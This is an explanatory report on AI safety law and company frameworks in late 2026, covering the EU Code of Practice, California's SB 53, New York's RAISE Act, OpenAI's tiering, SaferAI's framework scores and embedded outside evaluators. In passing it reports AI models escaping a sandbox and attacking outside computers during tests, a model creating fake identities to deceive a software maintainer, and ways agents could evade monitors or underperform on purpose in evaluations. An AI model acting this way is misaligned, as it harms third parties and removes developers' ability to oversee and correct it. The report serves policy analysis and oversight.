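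## What are developers required to do now?

The European and American laws in force in December 2026 mainly require large developers to assess severe risks, write a plan for managing them and report the worst accidents. They do not require a developer to keep a capable model offline, clear its memory or wait before letting it help build a successor. Whether a developer takes such precautions therefore depends largely on what it has put in its own plan.

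The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties are broad, so the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them. It lists ten commitments on safety and security, which the European Commission says concern only a small number of companies. Following the Code is optional, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

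California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording, but it isn't in force yet. Its transparency rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

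### Rules for each practice

The table compares the Code with the two state laws, using the full texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Practice | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet access | No specific rule. Sandboxes are a standard measure against a model copying itself out. | No specific rule | Nobody has to keep a model offline or check that an "offline" test really is offline. |
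| Tools and code | Companies should consider tool use as a source of risk and test models with the tools they are likely to have. | No specific rule | No action requires a person's approval. |
| Memory | No specific rule | No specific rule | Nobody has to test for planted memories or limit what an agent keeps. |
| Self-modification and automated research | Companies must assess self-improvement as a possible cause of losing control. | No specific rule, though plans must cover the risk of a model evading control | No change requires a person's approval. |
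| Internal deployment | A company may use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. | Plans must cover internal use, and large developers send the state summaries of its risks, normally every three months. | Nobody outside the company has to approve internal use. |

The Code's sandbox rule is meant only to stop a model from taking its own weights out of the company, and a company may use a different measure that achieves the same thing. A company could follow the rule and still have an accident like those in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, where Claude attacked other people's computers without taking its weights anywhere. However, the company would also have to consider the Code's broader requirements on cyberattacks and loss of control.

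However, if customers will use a model as a browsing agent, the Code expects evaluators to give it similar tools for realistic testing. Saved copies of web pages might be realistic enough, but a company could cite this requirement as a reason to test on the live web.

The Code covers memory only indirectly. A company should update its risk report if a model's abilities or uses change materially, and adding long-term memory to a popular agent could count as such a change. On automated research, the Code at least requires a company to tell the EU's AI Office how it expects to use other AI systems to develop the model over the next six months.

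### Publishing a plan or meeting a standard

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, security, outside assessment and internal use. The law doesn't specify how strict that approach must be. If the developer breaks its framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

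The law gives companies a reason to write their safety frameworks vaguely. If a company promises to check every week that its test computers are offline, then forgets and has an accident, it has clearly broken its framework. Another company that promised "appropriate network controls" can make the same mistake, have the same accident and still argue that its controls were appropriate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

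A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Its most ambitious promises may be in a different document, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's "Frontier Compliance Framework", published in December 2025, is likewise separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. A company could still be penalized for what it says in documents like these, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

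The Code comes closer to setting a standard. For weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, a company must define measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin. It must use state-of-the-art tests, and it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. But the company decides what is acceptable, so two companies could test the same model, make opposite decisions about releasing it and both comply.

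New York may eventually go further than California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write rules. Under the RAISE Act, a company also needs that office's agreement to change how often it reports on internal use, whereas California lets the company set another reasonable schedule. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

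### Which accidents must companies report?

Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack would probably fall under the five-day rule, if the rules cover internal tests at all.

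California normally allows developers 15 days to report an incident, and it requires them to report far fewer events. An incident qualifies if a loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's weights, causes death or injury. It also qualifies if a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The known break-ins of 2026 probably fell well short of these thresholds.

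The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it is excluded. The category could include a model that escaped and hid this from staff. It would not obviously include the fake identities that Mythos 5 created in AISI's test, because the model used them to deceive a software maintainer, not its developer.

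New York will shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep the same definition of an incident, so regulators will hear sooner about events that should be very rare. Both states keep individual reports confidential. California is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, and New York from 2028.

### How a framework leads to a decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) shows how a company gets from a test result to a release. For cyberattacks, it works roughly like this:

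1. **Test the model.** OpenAI runs automated tests that stand in for dangerous abilities. Some results can rule out a higher level of risk. If they don't, the company looks at further evidence, such as attacks by human experts or tests by outsiders.
2. **Assign a tier.** A Tier 1 model gives help similar to public resources or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model reached a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.
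3. **Add safeguards.** These depend on the model's abilities and on how OpenAI plans to release it. After release, the company also uses automated detection, human review and investigations to find out whether it needs more.
4. **Judge the remaining risk.** If it is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it. If it is acceptable, the company records why, and what would change its mind.

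A high tier therefore doesn't rule out a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after judging that it had reached the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is defined much like Tier 3. The important decision comes in the last step, and the framework gives no figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable, so an outsider who knew a model's tier still couldn't predict what OpenAI would do.

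The framework is less developed for other risks. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can address better by monitoring models after release. The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. Tier 2 includes models that can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read their reasoning. Such models might also do badly on purpose in the tests used to assign tiers.

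OpenAI's framework also contains something close to Tegmark's rule about the internet. Models run in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", meaning outgoing connections are limited unless staff allow them. Two months after the framework's date, OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox. It's hard to say whether this broke the framework, because the company did have a sandbox, but the models found a flaw in it.

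### What company frameworks leave out

Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on any criterion it left out, and a vague promise scored less than a firm one.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

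| Area | Median score | Best provisions combined | What was commonly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | A way to discover kinds of risk that are not already on the list |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% | A limit that combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | Developed measures against loss of control |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | A senior executive responsible for risk, and internal audits |
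| Overall | 18% | 51% | Promises specific enough for outsiders to check |

No company set a clear numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed. Most also lacked a clear commitment to stop development if safeguards proved inadequate. The four highest-scoring companies got only 50% on this point. After the researchers had finished, one of the four, Anthropic, dropped its promise to pause.

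The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, since other industries have had decades to develop their methods. The 51% is harder to dismiss because at least one company has already adopted each of the provisions behind it. Even so, the study measures only what companies promise in writing. Amazon scored 74% for protecting its models, the highest of the 12, after describing its security in nearly three pages. A company with equally good security but a shorter description would have scored lower. A company can also promise more than it does. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

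These frameworks mostly concern models, but customers increasingly use agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which a group of academic researchers published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents. Developers had published results from their own safety tests for only five of them, and only seven had any public information about outside testing. The researchers searched public documents and wrote to the developers, and they left an entry blank if they found no information. Some developers may therefore have tested their agents without publishing anything, and a buyer can't tell them from developers that did no testing. This makes the index much stronger evidence that developers don't publish test results than that they don't test.

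### Does the EU's law cover internal tests?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

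Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after their models hacked outside systems during tests. Euronews reported in October that officials had asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply because the models were being used for research. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the models reached real computers. The companies could answer that this phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory and that they never meant to run one.

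The exemption fits the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack better than it fits any model already on sale. The Code asks companies to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers won't apply to some of the tests in which developers know least about how a model will behave.

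### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In early December, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, arrange government evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would not set binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
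- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The government could also require limits on how quickly AI's abilities grow.

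Approval before release would come too late to prevent an accident in an internal test. The SAFE AI Act would provide evaluators who might notice a badly configured test, and a liability rule that would give a company like Hugging Face a clearer way to claim damages. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and Congress has not passed any of the three proposals.

### Evaluators inside the companies

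The state laws require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but don't guarantee those evaluators any particular access. The Code goes further by calling for independent evaluators to test a new model unless it is similar to one that has already passed, or the company can't find anyone qualified. It suggests that most tests need at least 20 working days.

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered some evaluators much more than this. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to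 delay publication. The Code normally limits such delays to 30 working days for independent researchers who study a released model.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to having resident bank examiners. The comparison is a little flattering, because bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank can't refuse them, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Redactions can also make a published report much less useful, as they did with METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

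Deep access can still reveal problems that a company has missed. Before the November agreements, one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitors, and learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the test began.
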